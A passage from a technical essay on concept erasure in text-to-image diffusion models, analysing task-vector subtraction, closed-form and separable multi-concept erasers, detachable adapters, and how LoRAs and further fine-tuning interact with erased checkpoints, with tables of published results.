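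If the scale λ is too small, the ability survives, and if it is too large, the model's other abilities suffer too. Ilharco and colleagues set it using held-out validation data. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) lowers the target accuracy as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of the performance on the control task. This rule is harder to apply to an image generator because nobody can list all the inputs that might produce a Van Gogh.

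### Erasing a concept by subtraction

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*. They argued that because methods such as ESD train on the concept's name, other inputs may still produce the concept. They wanted an edit that did not depend on any prompt.

For each concept they collected 30 images, half of them generated by the model itself and half found with Google Images. They fine-tuned the U-Net on these images for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with an empty caption. The model thus learned to draw the concept whatever the prompt. They then subtracted λ times the weight difference from the original. The erasure's own weight difference is therefore

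Δ = −λτ

The number of steps and the learning rate are the same as in the published ESD runs, but the erased model drifts λ times as far from the original as the fine-tuned model does.

Pham and colleagues tested subtraction on a toy diffusion model that they had trained to draw handwritten digits from prompts of eight numbers. They removed the digit 0 in two ways, by subtraction and by ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to produce other digits when given the prompt for 0. The two methods did about equally well on the usual test. Given the prompt for 0, the fine-tuned model drew a 0 in 1.4% of images and the model edited by subtraction did so in 0.4%, and both scored 97.3% on the remaining digits. Pham and colleagues then tried every prompt on a grid with five values per number, or 390,625 prompts in all. Some of these made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability.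 The model edited by subtraction was much less likely to do so on any prompt in the grid.

Such an exhaustive search is impossible in Stable Diffusion, so they chose λ using a sample of inputs. They computed 100 artificial word vectors that each made the original model produce the target, spread over five levels of similarity to the concept's name. They scored an edited model by its worst case, the highest CLIP similarity between the name and any image produced from these vectors or from the name itself. In one experiment on Van Gogh, they adjusted λ until this score fell below 0.24. With fewer than five word vectors, a low λ passed the test even though other inputs could still produce the style.

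A λ large enough to pass the erasure test with many inputs also damaged unrelated concepts. Leaving some layers of the U-Net unedited reduced the damage, though the best choice of layers differed between concepts. Pham and colleagues say it is unclear how to avoid serious deterioration when erasing many concepts.

For ten everyday objects, they measured how often a classifier recognised the erased object. They prompted each model first with the object's name, and then with an input found by a search on the erased model:

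| Model | Object's name | Searched input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9% | not given |
| Task vector | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |

When prompted with the object's name, subtraction was the weakest of the three erasers. It did far better against the search, but the 0.2% figure seems to overstate how well it erased the objects. A successful search should find inputs that produce the object at least as often as its plain name does. Yet the name "church" produced a recognisable church in 12.4% of images, compared with 0.4% for the searched input, and "parachute" produced a parachute in 19.2%, compared with 0%. The search evidently missed inputs that work better, so its failure doesn't show that the model can no longer draw these objects. Even so, the gap between subtraction and ESD is too wide to dismiss.

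### The 2025 comparison

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tested task vectors against six other erasers on ten objects and three art styles. It is not a fully independent check, since three of its seven authors also wrote the task vector paper. Its procedure was different: 500 images per concept, 200 steps, and a fixed λ of 1.75 for every concept. These are the classifier's results for objects under some of the methods:

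| Method | Erased object, by name | Erased object, searched input | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |

STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then trains against them. Subtraction resisted such a search about as well as STEREO and preserved more of the unrelated objects, but it scored 10 to 15 points lower on preservation than ESD and UCE. A λ tuned for each concept might have given a better balance.

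The task vector model did less well on another test, in which the researchers masked the middle of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had the erased models fill it in. It painted a recognisable continuation, which suggests that subtracting a task vector leaves some ability to paint in the style. However, a model can partly continue the brushstrokes around the gap, which weakens this evidence.

### Removing an erasure's own difference

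Conversely, subtracting Δ from an erased checkpoint returns θ0 by definition. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as the fine-tuned weights minus their own task vector, so its "negated" network is the pre-trained one. The paper's proof that this network has a higher expected error than the fine-tuned one therefore shows only that fine-tuning helped.

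The identity holds whatever the erased model contains, even if one replaces θe with a list of random numbers R of the same length. The difference is then R − θ0, and subtracting it from R returns θ0, the original model, which can paint in Van Gogh's style. This does not show that the random numbers contained his style.

The reversal becomes informative when the result is a checkpoint that nobody had before.

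### When someone has trained the erased model further

Suppose a user fine-tunes the erased checkpoint to paint watercolours and so moves its weights by τ. Subtracting the erasure gives

(θe + τ) − Δ = θ0 + τ

The result is the original weights plus the changes from watercolour training, even though that training was done on the erased weights. The algebra is exact for the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will generate the intended pictures. Nobody seems to have tested this on an erased image generator, so we have to reason about when it should work.

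For a single matrix the answer is simple. Let T be the change that the watercolour training made to it. For any input x,

(W0 + T) x = (We + T) x − ΔW x

The matrix loses the erasure's contribution and keeps everything else. If the erasure has no effect on x, the output stays the same. In a whole network, one layer's output is the next layer's input, so the two changes can interact. Let f be some measured quantity, such as the loss on watercolours. What the training adds to f on the erased weights differs from what it adds on the original weights by

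[f(θe + τ) − f(θe)] − [f(θ0 + τ) − f(θ0)] ≈ Δᵀ H τ

where H holds the second derivatives of f. The product is small if both changes are small, or if they affect parts of the computation that have little to do with each other. Watercolour training after the erasure of "golf ball" should therefore transfer well. Long training, or training on styles close to the erased one, is a worse bet.

The nearest evidence comes from adding task vectors. Ilharco and colleagues trained two vectors separately from θ0, then added both to it. One can read this as applying the second vector to weights that the first has already moved, although the second was trained from θ0. On average over all pairs of tasks, the combined models kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the specialised ones. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Most of the vectors were close to perpendicular, with the largest overlaps between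 similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. The models were classifiers and the scale of the added vectors was tuned, so the figures show only that such transfers are possible.

The transfer should fail when τ has undone part of the erasure. As an example, take the earlier pair of outputs with length 1 and an angle of 60 degrees between them, where the erasure moves "Van Gogh" from his original output o to the anchor's output v. If the user then trains on his paintings until the output is back at o, this training has contributed o − v. Subtracting Δ contributes another o − v, and the result is

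o + (o − v) = 2o − v

This vector has length 1.73 and points 30 degrees away from o, on the side opposite the anchor. The same thing can happen to a neighbour such as Monet if the erasure damaged his style and later training repaired it, because subtracting the erasure removes the damage but leaves the repair.

Sequential erasure is a special case. If a developer erases Van Gogh and then erases Picasso from the resulting checkpoint, the second change corresponds to τ. Subtracting the first change leaves the Picasso erasure applied to weights it wasn't trained on. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* predicts that this will weaken the later erasure, so it avoids sequential training.

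### When only one of several concepts should return

If a developer erases several artists' styles together and one artist later agrees to the use of theirs, the developer needs to remove one part of a joint edit. For UCE, the weight change is a sum of rank-one terms r_i e_iᵀ N⁻¹, one per target, where r_i = v*_i − W0 e_i is the shift intended for target i, and N combines the embeddings of all targets and preserved concepts. Subtracting term i restores concept i exactly and leaves the other listed concepts unchanged only if term i acts on none of those other concepts and no other term acts on concept i.

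This holds if all the embeddings in N are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix can then send each of them to any output one likes, so the least-squares problem has a solution with no error, whatever outputs one asks for. If one changes the desired output v*_1 for Van Gogh, the edited matrix must change its output for him and leave all the others alone. But v*_1 occurs only in the first term. That term must therefore act on Van Gogh's embedding and give zero for every other embedding on the list. (For a single concept to separate, it is enough that its own embedding is not a weighted sum of the rest.)

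The formula as written requires N to have an inverse, which it has only if the embeddings span all 768 dimensions. No more than 768 vectors can be independent, so the embeddings can both span the space and be independent only if there are exactly 768 of them. For a shorter list, a pseudo-inverse gives the smallest edit that meets every condition, and the terms still separate exactly. The other common remedy, a penalty μ‖ΔW‖² on the size of the change, replaces N with N + μI and makes the terms overlap unless the embeddings are perpendicular.

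The earlier two-dimensional embeddings show how much, now with all of them as targets. Van Gogh is at (1, 0), a second target is at (0.6, 0.8), and the last row adds a third at (0.6, −0.8).

| Targets in two dimensions | Van Gogh's own term moves him by | Each other term moves him by |
|---|---|---|
| Two, no penalty | 100% of r₁ | 0% |
| Two, penalty μ = 0.1 | 87% of r₁ | 7% of r₂ |
| Three, no penalty | 58% of r₁ | 35% of r₂ and 35% of r₃ |

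The last column shows how much of the edit remains at Van Gogh's embedding after his term is deleted. A residue of 7% would probably not matter, because concepts seem to vanish only after the weights have moved a good part of the way. Two residues of 35% might matter, particularly if all the targets share an anchor and the shifts point in similar directions. The other targets also lose some of their edit, because Van Gogh's term was helping to move them.

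An edit computed for Van Gogh alone cannot replace the joint term. The smallest such edit, r₁e₁ᵀ, also moves the second target by 60% of r₁. Subtracting it from the joint edit would restore Van Gogh exactly but push the second target 60% of r₁ in the opposite direction. *TRACE* remarks that one can make closed-form edits one by one or in a single system if the concepts are independent in embedding space. Independence is enough for the single system, but one-by-one edits of the kind *TRACE* uses require perpendicular embeddings.

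As with null-space edits, the separation is exact only for the vectors in N, so an unusual prompt could still produce slightly odd results in a restored style.

### Training the increments to be separate

No formula splits a jointly trained erasure into separate terms, but one can train the parts separately. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) expresses a combined model as the original plus a sum of task vectors, each with its own coefficient. If each vector erases one concept, setting a vector's coefficient to zero should restore the concept it erased.

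*Separable Multi-Concept Erasure* (SepME) builds the vectors so that this works. Each target's increment to W_K and W_V is a learned combination of directions in the null space of the embeddings of the empty prompt and all the other targets. The increment for Van Gogh therefore has no effect on the prompts used for Cezanne or Picasso.

This null space shrinks quickly because each prompt contributes 77 vectors. With nine targets, each increment has to avoid at most 9 × 77 = 693 independent vectors, which leaves at least 75 of the 768 directions free. With ten targets, the count could reach 770, which could leave none. Real prompts share some vectors, so the practical limit may be higher, but the published tests use at most three targets.

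In those tests, the researchers trained three increments for art styles and three for objects, then left out one increment at a time and checked whether the classifier recognised that increment's concept again. They did the same with three separate Concept Ablation runs.

| Concept left out | Original model | SepME | Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| Cezanne | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
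| Picasso | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Chain saw | 96% | 96% | 74% |
| Gas pump | 80% | 68% | 46% |
| Garbage truck | 94% | 92% | 80% |

The paper's text reports the 68% for Concept Ablation under Van Gogh, but its table lists it under Cezanne. The paper calls SepME's recovery nearly perfect, which is fair for everything except the gas pump. When the increments were trained together instead, the omitted styles returned at 95.6% to 100%.

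"Restoration" is a slightly misleading term, because the model without Van Gogh's increment is the original plus the increments for Cezanne and Picasso, and so never included his erasure. The experiment measures retention, meaning whether erasing two styles spares a third. It shows that the increments are separable, but is not evidence of what the fully erased model contains.

The erasures were less complete than the restorations. With all three separately trained increments applied, the classifier still detected Van Gogh in 30.8% of images and Cezanne in 32.0%, but no longer detected Picasso.

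SepME also supports requests that arrive one by one. Each new increment avoids the directions of earlier targets, but earlier increments cannot account for later targets. Leaving out a style's increment still restored the style at 95.6% to 100% for Van Gogh and Cezanne, and at 96.4% for Picasso, who came last and had the least protection.

The paper also tests its basic eraser without restricting it to perpendicular directions, which gives a rough indication of whether small increments are enough on their own. Measured as the sum of absolute weight changes divided by the number of layers, the basic eraser's changes were between 37 and 43 for the three styles, and those of Concept Ablation were between 147 and 158. If small size were enough, the basic eraser should have separated the styles much better. Yet when Van Gogh was left out, his style returned at only 54.4% with the basic eraser,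 compared with 63.6% with Concept Ablation. Cezanne returned at 71.6% and Picasso at 100% with the basic eraser. Small changes may have helped with Picasso, but they did not reliably keep one erasure from damaging another concept.

### Erasers as detachable add-ons

The simplest way to keep an erasure reversible is to store it as a separate add-on instead of merging it into the model's weights. A developer can then switch it off to get the original weights back, without computing any difference. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) builds each eraser, which it calls SPM, as a one-dimensional adapter. It tests combining these adapters to remove several concepts and transferring them to other models without new training.

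*TRACE* first edits the key and value matrices in closed form, then trains a separate LoRA for each concept. It points out that one can turn concepts on and off by applying or zeroing these LoRAs, but zeroing a LoRA leaves the concept partly erased because the closed-form edit remains. *TRACE* reports that this edit is often enough to make the model ignore the concept in simple prompts. Fully restoring the concept would also require removing that edit.

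During training, *TRACE* also uses prompts that name two targets, such as a cat and a dog sitting together, and penalises the model if either appears. This teaches the LoRAs to work as a group but doesn't ensure that the others still work when one is missing. The paper, a single-author preprint, merges all the LoRAs into the weights for its evaluation and never switches one off, so its claim about switching is untested.

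*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the first block of the text encoder, so restoring the original encoder undoes the erasure. Users can also attach the erased encoder to other models. *HyperErase* (2026) trains a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network, to produce a new eraser for each prompt, so there is no single Δ to subtract.

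Anyone who receives an eraser as a separate file can detach it as easily as its developer can. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure* raises this objection to add-on modules that steer a model's output, since users can remove them once the model is public. Merging the eraser into the weights prevents this kind of removal, because someone who has only the merged checkpoint doesn't know what difference to subtract.

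Even so, someone without access to the original model can sometimes recover its weights. Horwitz and colleagues showed this in 2024 for models fine-tuned with LoRA. A 2026 study examines a related question for pruned models.

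## LoRAs trained on the original, used on the erased model

When a user loads a LoRA made for the original model into an erased checkpoint, the adapter BA sits on different weights from the ones its maker trained it with. For a single matrix and an input x, the layer computes

We x + BA x = W0 x + BA x + ΔW x

The first two terms on the right are the layer's output when the LoRA runs on the original model. The last term, ΔW x, is the change that erasure adds. The LoRA's own contribution, BA x, is the same in both models, so whether the LoRA still works depends mostly on how large ΔW x is for the prompts people use with it.

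### The size of the disturbance

The earlier example of a complete redirection, with the identity matrix as W0, gives a rough idea. With o for the original output of "Van Gogh", the edit there is

ΔW = (v* − o) eᵀ

and e, o, v* and v* − o all have length 1. If another word has an embedding x of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 to e, the disturbance is 0.1 (v* − o), which is 10% of the length of that word's value. For "Van Gogh" itself the disturbance is 100%.

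A disturbance of 10% is small compared with the base model's output but may not be small compared with what the LoRA adds. If BA x has length 0.2, the disturbance is half as long. It cancels the adapter's contribution only if the two point in opposite directions. Otherwise it pulls the result slightly towards the anchor.

A cosine of 0.1 is also optimistic, because text embeddings tend to be more similar than that. With a cosine of 0.8, the minimal edit would disturb an unrelated word 80% as much as the erased one. How well an existing LoRA works on the erased model therefore depends heavily on how well the erasure protects other concepts. UCE reduces the disturbance for the concepts on its preservation list, and an exact null-space edit brings it to zero. But people often use an invented trigger word to get a LoRA's style, and that word is unlikely to be on a preservation list.

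Anyone with both checkpoints can check a particular LoRA by comparing ‖ΔW x‖ with ‖BA x‖ for the words in its prompts. Li and colleagues choose which concepts to protect using the prior shift, which is the square of a quantity similar to ‖ΔW x‖, computed for an edit with no preservation term. Every prompt contains the start-of-text token, so an edit that changes the output for this token disturbs every LoRA.

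Measurements without any LoRA show how much erasure changes the base model's output for other prompts. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* erased the cartoon dog Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared images of other concepts before and after the erasure. The table gives the FID between the two sets, and a higher score means a larger change.

| Method | Mickey | Spongebob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator |
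|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 129.1 | 113.9 | 72.2 | 45.9 | 55.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 110.9 | 79.5 | 71.2 | 96.4 | 55.7 |

The three cartoon characters were the closest to Snoopy by text embedding, and the researchers picked "legislator" at random. As the formula suggests, the change is largest for Mickey and much smaller for the legislator, though still well above zero. Even an unrelated LoRA would therefore run on a noticeably altered base. These scores do not show that a LoRA would fail, because an altered image isn't necessarily worse.

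The formula is exact only for a single matrix. In a whole network, the erasure can interact with the adapter, just as it can interact with later training when someone subtracts the erasure.

### What the formula predicts for different LoRAs

A LoRA that adds an unrelated style, such as watercolour, should work nearly as before on a model with "Van Gogh" erased. If the erasure protected other concepts, the LoRA's trigger word and the usual subjects of its prompts overlap little with "Van Gogh", so the edit disturbs them only slightly. If the erased concept is an object, such as a golf ball, a prompt for a golf ball in watercolour should produce the anchor object in watercolour, because the LoRA's style and the edit act on different words.

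The second kind of LoRA carries the erased concept itself. Here the result depends on which word calls it up.

If the maker trained the LoRA on Van Gogh's paintings with his name in the captions, the original model could already draw the style when training began. The adapter had to learn only a correction b = BA e, to be added to o. On the erased model the output for his name is

v* + b

In the example, o and v* are 60 degrees apart. If b points along o and has length 0.2, the angle between the result and o falls only to 51 degrees, so the picture should remain a plain painting. Halving the angle to 30 degrees would take a b as long as o itself. Recovering o exactly requires b = o − v*, which points directly away from the anchor. Training on the original model would not push a LoRA toward this vector, because that model never output v* for his name.

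(Training a new LoRA on the erased model is a different matter, since the training can supply whatever the erased weights lack, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests this for several erasure methods.)

The LoRA would have more to learn if the base model drew the concept badly. For an obscure artist, b might be long enough to restore the style when the prompt contains the artist's name.

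If the maker used a new trigger word instead, with embedding t, the original model had no idea what it meant. The LoRA then had to learn the whole step from W0 t to the style, so BA t ≈ o − W0 t. On the erased model the terms combine to

We t + BA t ≈ o + ΔW t

With a cosine of 0.1 between t and e, this is only 5 degrees away from o. The formula therefore predicts that Van Gogh's style comes back almost unchanged, because the edit redirected his name, which the LoRA does not use. The LoRA brings its own information about the style, so the style's return would not show that it was still in the erased weights.

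The third kind of LoRA relies on the base model to produce the concept and does not encode it itself. For example, a LoRA might be trained on night views of one village, with captions such as "the village in the style of Van Gogh". The base model would supply the style during training, so the LoRA would learn mainly the village. On a model with Van Gogh's style erased, the same prompt should produce a painting of the village without that style.

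| LoRA | What the adapter supplies | Predicted result on the erased model |
|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | The whole watercolour style | Works nearly as before |
| Van Gogh, under his own name | A correction to a style the base already knew | Plain painting |
| Van Gogh, under a new trigger word | The whole style | Van Gogh's style returns |
| A village, with Van Gogh's name in the captions | The village | The village as a plain painting |

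These predictions fit erasures that change W_K and W_V, but need some adjustment for other methods. A LoRA in the cross-attention layers can pass on the signal for Van Gogh's style, but later layers still have to turn it into brushstrokes. ESD-u and ConceptPrune alter those later layers, so they could weaken the style even under a new trigger word. They could also affect unrelated LoRAs that depend on the same layers.

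An erasure in the text encoder works differently again. It changes the input from x to x + δ and leaves the image network alone, so the layer computes

(W0 + BA)(x + δ) = W0 x + BA x + (W0 + BA) δ

Here the adapter also receives the changed input. If the encoder no longer gives "Van Gogh" a recognisable embedding, the name stops working as a prompt for both the base model and any LoRA that depends on it. A LoRA with a new trigger word would again be largely unaffected.

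### LoRAs moved between ordinary checkpoints

Research on moving LoRAs between models offers some support for the first prediction. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter that someone can train on one model and use on a related one without further training. Like SVDiff, it only shifts the singular values of a weight matrix, in this case the 320 largest. To move the adapter, the method projects it onto the directions of the new model's matrix:

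ΔW_new = U Uᵀ ΔW_old V Vᵀ

The singular value decomposition of the new matrix gives its output directions, the columns of U, and its input directions, the columns of V. The projection discards any part of the adapter that lies outside the span of these directions.

To decide where a transfer is likely to work, Farhadzadeh and colleagues measure how far two matrices share their directions:

Φ = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖_F² / n

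Here n is the number of directions compared. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Matching attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two related models scored above 0.8. One was Realistic Vision 3.0, a fine-tuned derivative of the same shape. The other was a smaller version that the team made by removing some attention blocks and retraining.

The score ignores the singular values, so multiplying a matrix by 0.5 doesn't change it. It also ignores which input direction maps to which output direction. Comparing all the directions of two square matrices of full rank gives a score of 1 even when the matrices are unrelated, because both sets span the entire space. The score is informative when it compares only the strongest directions. Two random sets of 320 directions in a space of 1,280 would score about 0.25, so a score above 0.8 for sets of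 that size would mean a real resemblance.

For an erased model, the score can be high even though the edit is complete. For example, the input directions of a full-rank cross-attention projection with 320 rows and 768 columns span 320 dimensions. A single-target UCE edit has rank one, so it adds at most one new input direction. The original and edited spaces therefore both fit into 321 dimensions and must share at least 319. If the edited matrix also has full rank, the input score is at least 319/320, or 99.7%, and the output score is exactly 1. Such a score is a reason to expect most LoRAs to fit the erased model, but it can't be used to detect that the projection now gives a different output for one word.

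The LoRA-X transfers worked reasonably well for three styles: blue flames ("BlueFire"), paintings and origami. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) then introduced ProLoRA, which transfers ordinary LoRAs and is also meant to keep the part of the adapter outside the main directions of the base matrix. The table shows results for both methods on transfers from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Realistic Vision 3.0. HPSv2 estimates how much people would like an image and how well it fits the prompt; higher is better. CSD-MMD compares the style of images from the transferred LoRA with the style of images from a LoRA trained directly on Realistic Vision; lower is better.

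| Style | LoRA-X, HPSv2: trained → transferred | ProLoRA, HPSv2: trained → transferred | ProLoRA, CSD-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueFire | 0.331 → 0.332 | 0.334 → 0.291 | 0.0061 |
| Paintings | 0.319 → 0.329 | 0.303 → 0.298 | 0.0034 |
| Origami | 0.334 → 0.329 | 0.269 → 0.276 | 0.0039 |

HPSv2 is weak evidence of whether the style transferred. In another ProLoRA experiment, a model scored 0.271 on the origami prompts without a LoRA and 0.244 with a trained origami LoRA. CSD-MMD is better evidence. In that experiment, the model without a LoRA had a CSD-MMD of 0.2394, about 40 to 70 times the scores in the table, although the comparison is rough because the base model is different. Images were somewhat less varied after the transfers. For the paintings style, the diversity score fell from 0.453 to 0.397 with ProLoRA and from 0.502 to 0.441 with LoRA-X.

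Neither study used an erased model as the target. Both also project the adapter before adding it, whereas a user who loads a LoRA into an erased checkpoint normally adds it unchanged. When a weight matrix is square and has full rank, UUᵀ and VVᵀ are identity matrices, so the projection returns the same adapter. Li and colleagues observe that the weight matrices they edit usually have full rank. The results for Realistic Vision therefore also apply to plain loading in square layers with full rank.

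Plain copying did worse than ProLoRA when Farhadzadeh and colleagues transferred an origami LoRA from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, to the smaller SSD-1B. CSD-MMD was 0.166 to 0.197 for copying, compared with 0.0245 for ProLoRA. But SSD-1B is a distilled model with fewer blocks, so copying requires deciding which SDXL layer corresponds to each of its layers. An erased checkpoint normally keeps every layer of the original in its place, which makes it a much easier target than SSD-1B. It is probably also an easier target than Realistic Vision, which has been changed to draw everything differently.

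Transferring a LoRA to a different model can lower image quality if the transfer changes the adapter's directions or discards part of it. In one test, LoRA-X copied only the shifts in the singular values and applied them to the new model's own directions. HPSv2 was 0.124, compared with 0.307 for the projected adapter, so the original directions were essential. In another test, LoRA-X projected an ordinary rank-32 LoRA onto the smaller version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and HPSv2 fell from 0.315 to 0.247. With ProLoRA, the same transfer lowered it only to 0.306. ProLoRA attributes the difference to the part of the adapter that the simpler projection discards. Loading a LoRA directly onto an erased model avoids both problems because the adapter is left unchanged.

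ProLoRA's tests on individual subjects are relevant to the prediction for new trigger words. Farhadzadeh and colleagues trained LoRAs on SDXL to draw particular objects and pets, such as one backpack or one cat, each triggered by the made-up word "sks". They then moved the LoRAs to SSD-1B, which had not been trained on these subjects. CLIP-I and DINOv2 measure how closely the images resemble the real subject.

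| Adapter on SSD-1B | CLIP-I | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.352 |
| Copied from SDXL | 0.719 | 0.475 |
| Transferred with ProLoRA | 0.737 | 0.501 |
| Trained on SSD-1B | 0.745 | 0.539 |

Even plain copying gave 88% of the improvement from direct training when measured by CLIP-I, and 66% when measured by DINOv2. A LoRA can evidently carry a concept into a model that lacks it. An erased model may be a harder target than SSD-1B in one respect, because erasure may have changed the layers that generate the concept, whereas SSD-1B simply hadn't learned the subject.

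### Erasures moved to fine-tuned models

One can also test the combination from the other side, by taking a fine-tuned model and adding an erasure made for the original. If D is the change from fine-tuning, the order makes no difference:

(W0 + D) + ΔW = (W0 + ΔW) + D

Adding the erasure to the fine-tuned model therefore gives the same weights as adding the fine-tuning to the erased model. If the fine-tuning is a LoRA, its weight change D is the product BA. So testing an erasure on someone else's derivative also tests how the derivative's changes behave on an erased base, as long as the researchers reuse the old erasure.

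The designers of SPM, the *One-Dimensional Adapter*, ran such a test. For each layer, an SPM consists of one vector v_reg that responds to the input and one vector v_sig that it adds to the output. On any model with a weight matrix W̃ of the right shape, the layer then computes

W̃ x + γ (v_regᵀ x) v_sig

With γ = 1, an SPM is a rank-one erasure with ΔW = v_sig v_regᵀ. SPMs trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase cartoon characters were applied unchanged to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three popular derivatives, ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper 8. In the published samples, the characters disappear and other subjects look much the same. This fits the prediction for fine-tuning that uses the base model's knowledge. The derivatives presumably inherited Mickey and Pikachu from Stable Diffusion, so redirecting the inherited concepts is enough to erase them.

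SPM scales its erasure by a factor γ, which it sets to the larger of the similarity between the whole prompt and the target's name and the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt. A long description of a starry village that mentions Van Gogh has a similarity of only 0.46 to his name, but it contains the whole name, so γ is 1. For an unrelated prompt γ is low, which shrinks the disturbance whatever the direction of v_reg. With Snoopy erased, this helped keep the FID for legislators at 7.4, compared with 55.2 for ESD. An erasure merged into the weights has the same strength for every prompt, so unrelated LoRAs should be disturbed more on a merged checkpoint than the SPM samples suggest.

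SPM's erasure was also fairly mild on the model it came from. After SPM erased Snoopy, a CLIP classifier labeled 20% of the images as the replacement concept rather than Snoopy, compared with 78% for ESD. The evidence for transfer is a set of selected samples without a comparable score, so it doesn't show how often the characters still appear in the derivatives' images.

Recomputing the edit for the fine-tuned model is a different test. In the explicit formula that Li and colleagues use to estimate an erasure's effects, the first factor is the weight matrix of the model being edited. UCE has the same property. If someone runs such a method on a model that already contains a LoRA, the single-target edit becomes

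ΔW_new = (W0 + BA)(a − e) qᵀ = ΔW + BA (a − e) qᵀ

where a is the anchor's embedding and qᵀ is the row that picks out the target, scaled so that qᵀe = 1. The extra term replaces the adapter's response to the target's name with its response to the anchor's name.

The difference matters most for a LoRA that carries the erased concept. Suppose a LoRA for an obscure artist adds a vector b to the output for his name and nothing to the output for "painting". With the old erasure, the output for his name is v* + b, and the style may come back if b is large. The recomputed erasure removes the adapter's contribution, so the output is v*. Neither edit affects a new trigger word unless its embedding overlaps with that of the artist's name.

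Running SPEED in the usual way on DreamShaper or Realistic Vision would therefore measure how well the method works on those derivatives. It would not show that an erasure made for Stable Diffusion survives their fine-tuning, or that LoRAs made for Stable Diffusion work on a SPEED-edited checkpoint. The same applies to any erasure method that reads the current weights before changing them, including ESD, which takes its training target from the model it edits.

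### A LoRA on erased image networks

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* contains a nearly direct test. Its main method, HiRM, edits the first block of the text encoder to move the encoder's final output for the target towards a random vector or a broader concept. To test whether HiRM works with existing add-ons, the researchers combined the edited encoder with an image network carrying a LoRA that makes Stable Diffusion 1.5's images more attractive. For comparison, they applied the same LoRA to image networks edited with the erasure methods UCE and MACE. MACE itself trains LoRA modules and targets large numbers of concepts.

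They did this once for dogs and once for frogs, with prompts of the form "An image of beautiful" followed by the object. The LoRA was presumably made for the unedited model, since it was meant to improve ordinary images.

With UCE and MACE, the erased animal did not reappear when the LoRA was added. This agrees with the formula, because the LoRA improves what the base model draws and does not add dogs itself. Erasing dogs did affect unrelated objects. The UCE model drew the cat in a different pose, and the MACE model drew no cat and added unrelated artifacts. With HiRM, the dog disappeared from a park scene while the trees behind it remained, and cats and lakes were preserved. Diff-QuickFix, an older method that edits a single matrix in the text encoder, also combined well with the LoRA.

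The erasure alone could explain some of the damage, without any clash between the LoRA and the erased weights. On the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which involves no such LoRA, after UCE erased one object, only 39% of the models' images of other objects were recognised as the right object. MACE's result is harder to explain this way, since its models reached 98.5% on the same measure. Its missing cat might therefore result from an interaction with the LoRA, but it might also result from the different base model or an unlucky sample. Images from the erased networks without the LoRA, made with the same prompts and random seeds, would help to distinguish these explanations.

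The test also did not measure whether the LoRA made the erased models' images as attractive as the original model's. The samples show whether the right objects are present. A more informative experiment would use a LoRA with a recognisable style, such as origami, and compare that style on the original and erased models with a measure like CSD-MMD. It would start with unrelated subjects and move to subjects increasingly close to the erased concept.

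HiRM also reports numbers for a related case. It trained six LoRAs on the text encoder, each to erase a different art style, and merged them by averaging their weights. Each LoRA was then used together with five others that were not involved in its training.

| Measure | Six merged erasers | One style erased with HiRM |
|---|---|---|
| Erased styles no longer recognised | 88.3% | 95.5% to 96.2% |
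| Other styles recognised | 65.6% | 89.3% to 92.7% |
| Objects recognised | 98.8% | not compared here |

The damage fell almost entirely on other styles and hardly affected objects, as one would expect if each adapter mainly disturbs inputs that resemble its own target. The six disturbances also add up, so an existing style LoRA should work less well on a base with many styles erased than on a base with only one erased. The comparison with single-style erasure is imperfect because those figures come from HiRM's standard version, which trains the first block directly.

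The prediction that existing LoRAs will mostly work on an erased SDXL or FLUX checkpoint is an inference. For SDXL, there is some indirect evidence from adapters transferred with ProLoRA to RealVisXL 3.0, a fine-tuned derivative of SDXL, which had CSD-MMD scores of 0.0013 for BlueFire and 0.0016 for paintings. The prediction is less certain for FLUX, because its text and image inputs pass through the same transformer blocks. An edit to those blocks can affect image features as well as words, so ΔW x may not be small even when the prompt avoids the erased concept.

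## Whether closeness shows that the concept is still there

Erased checkpoints usually lie near their originals, which suggests an argument about what erasure does:

1. The erased checkpoint is close to the original.
2. A change that small cannot remove what the model knows about the concept.
3. So the knowledge is still in the weights, and the erasure only blocks access to it.

The first premise mostly holds, except for models that have had many concepts erased one after another. The second is much more doubtful. The conclusion could still be true of some methods, for reasons unrelated to distance.

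"Still in the weights" can also mean either that some input makes the erased model produce images in Van Gogh's style, or that further training restores the style sooner than the same training would teach it to a model that was never trained on his paintings. A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

### Two edits of the same size

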